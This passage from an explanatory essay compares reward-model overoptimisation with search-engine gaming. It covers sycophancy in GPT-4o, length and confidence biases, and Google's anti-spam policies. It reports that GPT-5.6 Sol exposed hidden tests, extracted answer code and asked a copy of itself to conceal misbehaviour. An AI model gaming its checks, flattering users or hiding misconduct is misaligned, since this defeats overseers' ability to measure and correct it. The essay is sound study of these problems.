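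Singhal's team then replaced the reward model, which had learned from thousands of preferences, with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a set length. Training with the formula worked about as well. On the web questions, simulated judges chose the resulting answers over the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. For conversation, the figures were 64% and 63%.

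But length can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the judges chose it only 48% of the time on the web questions, although it was longer than the answers from the length-trained model. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model also reduced the gain. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty blocks shortcuts such as repetition, leaving more descriptive writing as the easiest way to add length. The judges were also language models, and may have favoured length themselves.

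People in these data only slightly favoured longer answers, but on the web questions the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model had turned a weak preference for length into a strong one, much like the SEO tools that recommend every blogger match the average length of the top-ranking pages.

Reward models can also favour formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and bold text among the features that can affect scores regardless of how helpful an answer is. These are easy to change, like the headings on a recipe page.

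The habits of trained models are better evidence of what their gatekeeper rewards than web pages are of what Google rewards. Recipe bloggers may write long essays because they believe a rumour about Google, or because an essay has room for advertisements. Neither reason applies to a model, because training adjusts it according to the actual scores of its answers. If its answers get longer, training rewarded length, either directly or through a feature that goes with it.

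### Flattery in GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

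OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, along with other changes to memory and data, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

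In Kleinberg and Raghavan's student example, adding a second score made cheating less worthwhile. OpenAI's change seems to have had the opposite effect, because it added a score that flattery could raise, which reduced the influence of one that was harder to raise that way.

Before release, automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model.

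OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in A/B tests. If it used that feedback to test the new model, it was checking the model partly with the same proxy it had trained it on. A favourable result would then show that training had raised the ratings, but not that the answers were better. The testers' vague unease looked like weaker evidence, but it came from people who had read the answers, and it didn't depend on the ratings.

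OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. On Sunday, after seeing how the model behaved, it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". YouTube had a similar problem when it rewarded clicks.

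The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI described it as an early assessment. The company didn't publish the signals' weights or a comparison with a version trained without the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

### Whether newer reward models have the same faults

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. For each school mathematics question, it compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171, then with a padded correct one of about 477. The padding shouldn't affect how often the models score the correct answer higher.

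The oldest reward model showed the familiar bias towards length. But several newer ones scored long answers so low that short wrong answers could beat padded correct ones. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

Flattery has been more persistent. The researchers took questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%.

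All five reward models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated confidently than when they included an admission of doubt. When the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores would reward a model for sounding certain whether or not it is right. But Fein and colleagues didn't train anything on these reward models, so they didn't measure how much of each bias would carry over.

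In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 3 billion parameters and subtracted points from its reward for every token it wrote. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers also rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of factual questions it answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty had left both confidence and accuracy where they started.

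Scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so anyone who checked only length and that test would have thought the correction had worked. Lamparth and colleagues think that penalising length discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models score unhedged answers higher. Penalising one easy feature shifted the pressure to another, just as Google's measures against crude link spam increased demand for articles with a paid link in the middle. The experiment covers one small model and one reward model, so other combinations may behave differently.

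Telling an AI judge what to value may not be enough either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers on a list of named qualities and learns how much weight to give each. The reward model learned those weights from the choices of Gemma, a Google language model told to follow principles written by Anthropic. The principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still learned a positive weight for it. Because the qualities are named, developers can at least see this weight and change it.

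### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

For programming tasks, the gatekeeper is often a set of software tests that checks whether a program works. Flattery can't change the result of a test, as it can change the score from a model of people's opinions. But a test is also a proxy, and an AI system that can run code may find ways to pass it without doing the task.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January (METR, 2026), but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more.

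METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

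| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. The highest is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. The middle one has such a wide interval because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks.

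A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 80% if the tester counts it as success, and 60% if the tester leaves those five tasks out. The first rule assumes that the model would have failed all five tasks without cheating, the second that it would have completed them all, and the third that it would have done as well as it did on the others. The tester can't tell from the recorded attempts which assumption is right.

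The two lower figures also assume that METR caught all the cheating, because any exploit it missed would count as an honest success. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often the model cheats.

The lowest figure isn't necessarily the safe one to believe. It may be a fair estimate of how much honest work the model will deliver under those instructions, but it could badly understate what the model is able to do. To judge the model's abilities, METR relied more on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that they were not far beyond those of other leading models. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

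A search engine has a similar problem when it detects that a good page has bought links. Ignoring those links doesn't show how many the page would have earned honestly.

### When theory predicts serious harm

None of this shows that optimising a proxy must end badly, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which it does. In its model, a designer cares about several qualities of the world but can include only some in the objective. More of any quality is better, but each uses up a limited resource, such as readers' attention. A machine that keeps improving the included qualities will eventually take the resource from the others. If the process settles, each omitted quality ends at its lowest possible level.

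Their worked example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Limited attention means that the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is harder. It leaves out diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement quality, and well-being, which is the hardest of the four. With invented starting values, and assuming that nothing can fall below zero, optimisation could go like this:

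| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises at every stage, while total value rises and then falls, much like Gao's gold score. The system is beneficial until the midpoint because it began with too little revenue and engagement.

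The final loss is modest here because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large if an omitted quality can fall far enough, and if no quality can rise or fall without limit while total value stays above some fixed level. The second condition fails if, for example, enough extra revenue could always make up for lower well-being. The theorem also assumes that the machine fully optimises an objective that never changes.

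*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that penalizing a model for moving away from the starting model may not help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. In that case, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the starting model and being no more useful than it was.

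For example, suppose one in a trillion of the starting model's answers scores above a million by mistake. If training makes such answers appear once in 10,000 times, the average score rises by at least 100, but users gain nothing because the high scores are errors. The other 9,999 answers in 10,000 are the same as before, so the KL divergence from the starting model is less than 0.002 and the penalty is tiny.

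If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a score of a million would be so unlikely that the same change would produce a divergence of about 50 million. The penalty would rule out that change. For such light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty can make the best model more and more useful. They also examined some reward models, whose errors looked light-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar difference between bell-curve and power-law errors.

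The favourable half of this result is hard to reconcile with Gao's experiments, in which the gold score fell. This is probably because a reward model's errors depend on features such as length, rather than being random noise, and optimisation can change those features in every answer at once. Light tails may therefore rule out one kind of disaster without preventing ordinary overoptimisation.

### Where the comparison with publishing is weak

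In publishing, many writers compete for the same readers, and this can make gaming worse, as it did for the recipe writers. Overoptimisation can also happen without competition. A model in training has no rivals, but Gao's gold score still fell, even when a program only chose among answers.

A single optimiser can also make the result more uniform. A cook who dislikes long recipe pages may still find a blogger who never thinks about rankings. But if training makes a popular model flatter people, everyone who uses that version gets the same flattering model.

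Readers can also leave a bad web page, which limits gaming in Immorlica and colleagues' model. AI training has no equivalent unless the designers build one into the reward. The penalty on KL divergence limits how far training changes the AI, but it depends only on how much likelier an answer has become, so it penalizes useful and harmful changes alike.

The comparison also seems to fail for deliberate manipulation. A shop that buys links wants customers, and would look for another trick if Google blocked that one. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

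That difference has become smaller. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Whether or not the model has aims of its own, developers who train away only the cheating they detect may be left with cheating that is harder to detect, as Google was with paid links. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this model's misconduct was so open, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct.

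Developers control how their models are trained, which is the best reason to expect a better outcome than on the web. They can stop training at any step or go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. Google can't order publishers to stop optimising, and when it changes its formula, the old pages and the people who wrote them are still there.

But stopping early helps only if the developer knows when to stop. In Gao's experiments, the penalty on KL divergence worked much like early stopping. It ended the process sooner but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. The researchers could see where the gold score peaked because they had defined the truth as the output of a program. A company that trains a model for the public has no gold score, so it has to ask people to judge the answers, and some of those people will prefer flattering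 answers.

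## What reduces the distortion, and what does it cost?

The usual response to a gamed proxy is to change the formula. Google does this often, and it made three of its best-known changes to how it judges writing in 2011, 2022 and 2024.

### Panda, Helpful Content and March 2024

By 2011, companies known as content farms were publishing huge numbers of cheap articles to match whatever people searched for. That February, Google released an update called Panda, which lowered the rankings of sites that copied text from elsewhere or offered readers little. Google said the update noticeably affected 11.8% of searches.

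Google's engineers told *Wired* how they built the Panda search update. They asked outside testers to look at sites and answer questions such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card. They then looked for measurable signals that separated the sites testers trusted from the rest. Much like a reward model, Panda extended people's judgements of a sample of sites to the whole web.

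Google's Helpful Content system followed in August 2022. It scored whole sites automatically and ranked them lower if much of their material seemed to be written for search engines. In March 2024, Google merged it into the main ranking system and added spam rules, including one against publishing pages in bulk to manipulate rankings. Google's Pandu Nayak said the company had measured a fall of up to 40% in "unhelpful content". Since Google both defined and measured unhelpfulness, the figure is weak evidence of whether readers were happier.

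Bevendorff and colleagues found that updates reduced affiliate spam, but mostly for a short time. Google has kept issuing them, and Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) lists a spam update that finished in October.

A score for a whole site is harder to game than a score for each page. A food blogger can fix one page in an afternoon, but may need years to improve a thousand. She also has a reason not to pad any page, because padding could lower the scores of her good ones. But a mistake in scoring the site hurts every page on it.

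Even an accurate program can demote many honest sites. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites are content farms, and the program catches 90% of the farms but wrongly flags 5% of the honest sites. It will demote 90 farms and 45 honest sites. The program is right about 94.5% of all sites, yet a third of those it demotes are honest. The owners of honest sites may also lose more than the owners of content farms, who can start again under another name.

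### A site that tested air purifiers

HouseFresh is a small site that buys air purifiers with its own money and tests them, according to Nieman Lab. It earns a commission when readers buy through its links. In spring 2024, the site reported that its visitors from Google had fallen from 4,000 a day in October 2023 to 200 a day, most of whom had searched for the site by name (HouseFresh, 2024).

It blamed the March 2024 update for a 91% loss of search traffic. A fall from 4,000 to 200 is 95%, so if both figures are right, some of the loss came earlier. Its page on the best budget air purifiers had ranked second since May 2023, but now sat below sponsored posts, a 2016 answer on the question site Quora, general lists from large publishers and 64 shopping listings. Many of those lists recommended products costing over $1,000.

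Search Engine Land's *Small review site lost 91% of its Google traffic* (2024) replies that Google doesn't owe anyone traffic, and that site owners made the same complaint after an update in 2003. HouseFresh's managing editor, Gisele Navarro, had already conceded the first point. The fall in traffic doesn't show whether the pages that replaced hers were better, which is what matters to readers. Navarro also competes with the publishers she criticises, but if she describes the results correctly, people looking for a cheap air purifier got worse answers than before.

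Navarro also describes how larger publishers adapted. *Forbes*, a business magazine, published thousands of articles about cats and dogs, most of them in the section of its site that earned commission on pet insurance. She believes it did this to build authority on pets. If she is right, a signal meant to favour sites that know their subject gave *Forbes* a reason to publish articles outside its main subject.

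### Renting out a reputation

One of the March 2024 rules banned "site reputation abuse", in which an established site hosts another company's pages so that they rank higher than they would elsewhere. For example, a newspaper might let a coupon company publish discount codes on its domain.

Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) tightened the rule that November, so publishers could no longer defend such pages by saying their own staff supervised them. Freelance articles and properly marked affiliate links break the rule only if they are published to exploit the host's ranking signals. A publisher can usually fix a violation by moving the pages to a new domain with no reputation, but not by moving them to another part of the same domain.

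When Google began to act against German sites in January 2025, the SEO writer Christian Kunz checked a search for coupon codes that had previously returned many news sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reports that he found no third-party pages in the top results. This is the result Google wanted, but the evidence is one observer's report of one search.

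The rule itself relies on a proxy, which is who wrote the page. Changing who employs the writer doesn't make an article more useful to a shopper. HouseFresh asked what would happen if a publisher hired staff to write the same articles, and pointed to *U.S. News & World Report*, which was advertising for an editor to publish 70 to 80 updates to shopping content a month.

#### The European inquiry

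Publishers argued that Google's anti-spam policy penalised an ordinary source of income. On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into the policy under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to treat business users fairly. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that the policy affected "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise" their sites. Euronews' *Brussels to probe Google for allegedly demoting news in search results* (2025) reports that Google risked a fine of up to 10% of its parent company's annual turnover and that the Commission expected to finish within 12 months.

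In spring 2026, Google offered to change its spam policy, according to Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) then announced that, from 30 August, manual penalties under that policy would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead rank the penalized section independently of the rest of the site. Some publishers who appeal can also take the dispute to mediation.

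Google has kept the policy, even in Europe, where it still notifies publishers of violations. A Commission spokesman nevertheless welcomed the "repeal of this policy", according to Reuters' *Alphabet's Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). The Commission said it would monitor how Google applies the new version, so the dispute may not be over. About two months later, Google emailed the owners of penalised sites about the change, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* (2026).

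A demotion pushes a page below the position it would otherwise hold, while separation only removes the help it got from its host site (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*).

Suppose a coupon section would get 40,000 visits a month on its own domain and gets 70,000 on a newspaper's. If Google finds the section, ranking it separately from the newspaper returns it to 40,000 visits, and demoting it cuts it to 10,000. If Google finds half of all such sections and ranks them separately, the average is 55,000 visits, so a section still gains 15,000 on average by renting space from the newspaper. If Google demotes the ones it finds, the average is 40,000, the same as on the section's own domain.

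But a newspaper that Google wrongly accuses loses 60,000 visits under demotion and 30,000 under separation. Separation, the European arrangement, therefore does less harm when Google makes a mistake, but it is also a weaker deterrent to publishers that do break the rules. Google faced the same choice with paid links, which it could either penalise or ignore.

### What secrecy costs honest writers

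Google publishes its policies but keeps the ranking formula secret so that writers have to guess which tricks work. The secrecy also hurts people who aren't trying to trick anybody.

After HouseFresh lost its traffic, SEO professionals told Navarro that the cause might have been anything from using the word "air" too often to having titles that weren't cool enough. She says that people who work at Google were as puzzled as everyone else. Other independent sites were deleting articles or making them less optimised, hoping to recover. HouseFresh refused because doing so would have lost it readers from other search engines. If the deletions were unnecessary, sites removed pages that were useful to readers because of a rumour.

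Secrecy can also make the gatekeeper less accurate. If the school that wants families with more than 100 books hides its bar of 140, a family with 110 may guess that 120 is enough, buy ten more, and lose a place it deserved. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), by Ghalme and colleagues, calls the resulting loss of accuracy the "price of opacity". Secrecy helps only if it discourages enough buying that the school can lower the bar.

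Immorlica and colleagues' model gives another reason to doubt secrecy, though a weak one. In the model, making gaming harder can lower average quality when readers are identical. But quality there isn't the same as value to readers, and content creators know what every trick will gain them. A blogger who doesn't know may waste her time on useless tricks, or may give up on tricks and test her oven temperature instead.

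A gatekeeper can keep its weights secret and still tell people which rule they have broken. Under the reputation policy, Google notifies the publisher and accepts appeals. Publishers could complain to EU regulators because Google had published the rule and told them when it applied, whereas HouseFresh had only theories about its ranking to argue from.

### Asking people what they think

A gatekeeper can also measure something closer to the target. Google does this when it has human raters judge the results of a proposed ranking formula. Their ratings don't directly change the rank of the pages they judge, so a publisher gains little by trying to please one rater. But raters cost money, and they may not know whether a pancake recipe works unless they cook it.

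In 2021, YouTube described surveys that ask viewers to give one to five stars to a video they have watched. Only videos that get four or five stars count towards what the company calls "valued watch time". Most people don't answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings and held back some real answers to check the predictions.

The predictions are another proxy, and a creator can raise her predicted rating by copying features of videos that people rated highly. Ratings also depend on when people are asked. A cook who has just watched a cheerful video about apple pie may give it five stars, then find an hour later that the middle of her pie is raw. Asking her the next day would be better, but fewer people would reply.

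People may also want things that a platform would rather not encourage. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger but also less from their political opponents.

### Two experiments on X

Researchers used to need a platform's help to test a different ranking. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) instead used a browser extension that reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence.

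The extension moved these posts down the feeds of some randomly chosen participants in one experiment, and up in another. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer of the posts raised the ratings by a little more than two points, and seeing more lowered them by a similar amount. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in American attitudes.

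Two points is a small change for one person, and ten days is too short to show whether it lasts. But random assignment means the reordering probably caused the change.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect in the other direction, perhaps partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the ranked feed. Neither switch measurably changed how people felt about the other party.

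The second experiment suggests that a platform can't undo the effects of a ranking just by removing it. Both experiments measured readers, and neither shows how writers would respond, because hardly anyone who posts on X would notice that a few thousand people were seeing a different feed. If X itself moved hostile posts down, people who wanted an audience would have a reason to learn what the language model misses. They might use sarcasm, or put the insult in a picture.

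### Removing the advantage of length

When designers know what a proxy wrongly rewards, they can try to remove its effect from the score. In the AlpacaEval test, a language model answers 805 instructions, and a second model compares each answer with one from a fixed competitor. This judge favours long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, corrects for this with a regression, a formula fitted to past results.

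The regression predicts the log-odds that an answer wins, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. It adds up terms for how good the two models are, how much longer one answer is than the other, and how well each model handles that instruction. After estimating the weights, the researchers set the length difference to zero and calculate how often the model would have won.

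Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, so its log-odds are about 0.41. If its extra length contributed 0.5 of that, the corrected log-odds are −0.09 and the corrected win rate is about 48%. The model had looked better than its competitor only because it wrote more. (The real calculation does this for every instruction and averages the results.)

To see how easily a developer could game AlpacaEval, the researchers told one model to be brief or wordy. Depending on the instruction, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from unnamed models. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

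The correction doesn't require anyone to collect new judgements, but it can be unfair to a model whose answers are longer because they contain something useful. The people who vote on Chatbot Arena may also like long or nicely formatted answers, so agreement with their votes doesn't prove that the bias has gone.

Correcting for length also leaves every other weakness in place. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), by Zheng, Pang and colleagues, describes a "model" that gave the same reply to every instruction. The reply answered nothing, but its layout confused the judge, and the "model" achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. Less extreme methods could use bold type or a confident tone to raise scores. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, their model's answers became more confident and less accurate.

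### Choosing from the top tenth

Designers can optimise the proxy less instead of improving it. In AI training, early stopping and penalties for moving far from the starting model do this. They limit the damage from overoptimisation, but they give up any real improvement that further optimisation would have brought.

Jessica Taylor proposed another method in *Quantilizers* (2016). A program ranks the options by the proxy, then picks at random from the top tenth, or some other top fraction, instead of always taking the first. Suppose a program ranks 1,000 recipe pages, and one that gives dangerous advice about home canning comes first because its owner gamed the score. A cook who is given the top result will always get that page. If the program picks at random from the top 100, her chance of getting it is 1 in 100.

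This gives her lower quality on average. If quality and error follow independent bell curves of the same width, as in the earlier example, the top page of 1,000 is expected to be about 2.3 points better than average, compared with only about 1.2 points for a random page from the top 100.

The protection works only if bad options are rare to begin with. On the open web, a spammer can publish 100 dangerous pages and fill the top tenth, much as link farms filled the web with pages made to boost other pages' rankings. A developer who samples answers from her own model doesn't face spammers, but the model itself may produce bad answers often enough to defeat the protection.

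### Checks that don't affect the score

A developer can also keep a measure out of the objective and use it only to check whether the proxy still works. If the proxy score rises while the held-out measure falls, the developer should stop optimizing the proxy.

The measure becomes less useful if people use it too often to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a model would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and a developer tests each on 400 questions. By chance alone, the highest score will be about 74%. If she releases that version and reports its score, she has turned her test into another proxy. She would need to test it on new questions to find out that it is no better than the others.

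OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not receive the model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, during reinforcement learning. If graders scored the reasoning, training could make it look better without making the model behave better, and developers would lose a way of noticing misconduct. The drawback is that developers also can't reward honest reasoning directly. Even when graders don't score the reasoning, it may not stay informative, because training on the answers can still change it.

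#### Random audits

On the web, people can check a small sample of pages closely. If 1% of all pages are gamed, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If gamed pages collect at the top of the ranking, as they did when Eiron and colleagues tested PageRank, auditors will find them sooner by looking there.

Audits can also deter people from cheating. Suppose a reviewer saves $400 by pretending to have tested a pair of headphones. Each year, Google audits 2% of review sites and removes any that can't show evidence of their tests. A site that earns $50,000 a year from search faces an average loss of $1,000, which is more than the reviewer saves by pretending. But a throwaway site that earns $5,000 faces an average loss of only $100, so the audits wouldn't make pretending unprofitable for its owner.

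Audits therefore work best on publishers with something to lose. Audits also take up honest reviewers' time, since HouseFresh would have to keep records of every test. A careless auditor could also remove the wrong site.

### Which remedies change a writer's incentives?

In the recipe example, an hour of real work added 1 to a page's score and an hour of padding added 3. Suppose the search engine corrects for length, so that padding adds nothing. If a writer can add 2 by spending the hour on fake photographs of her kitchen tests, she will do that instead of real work, which still adds only 1.

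Most changes to ranking formulas make a particular trick less effective without increasing the reward for real work. If a search engine ranks a newspaper's coupon section separately from the rest of the site, the coupon company no longer benefits from the newspaper's reputation, but it can look for another advantage. Keeping the formula secret makes the next trick slower and harder to find.

A gatekeeper can change the incentive itself by asking cooks the next day whether the recipe worked. If their answers count enough in the ranking and are hard to fake, a writer gains more from an hour spent testing the oven temperature than from an hour of photography. Site-wide scores and audits with penalties discourage cheating, because a writer who cheats on one page puts her good pages at risk. All of these methods cost more than editing a formula, and the penalties do the most harm when the gatekeeper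 is wrong.

Penalties also work differently in AI training. A publisher may behave better because she knows she could be audited. Training changes a model only through the scores it receives, so an audit kept out of those scores can't discourage cheating during that training. Developers can only use its results to decide whether to stop training or go back to an earlier version.
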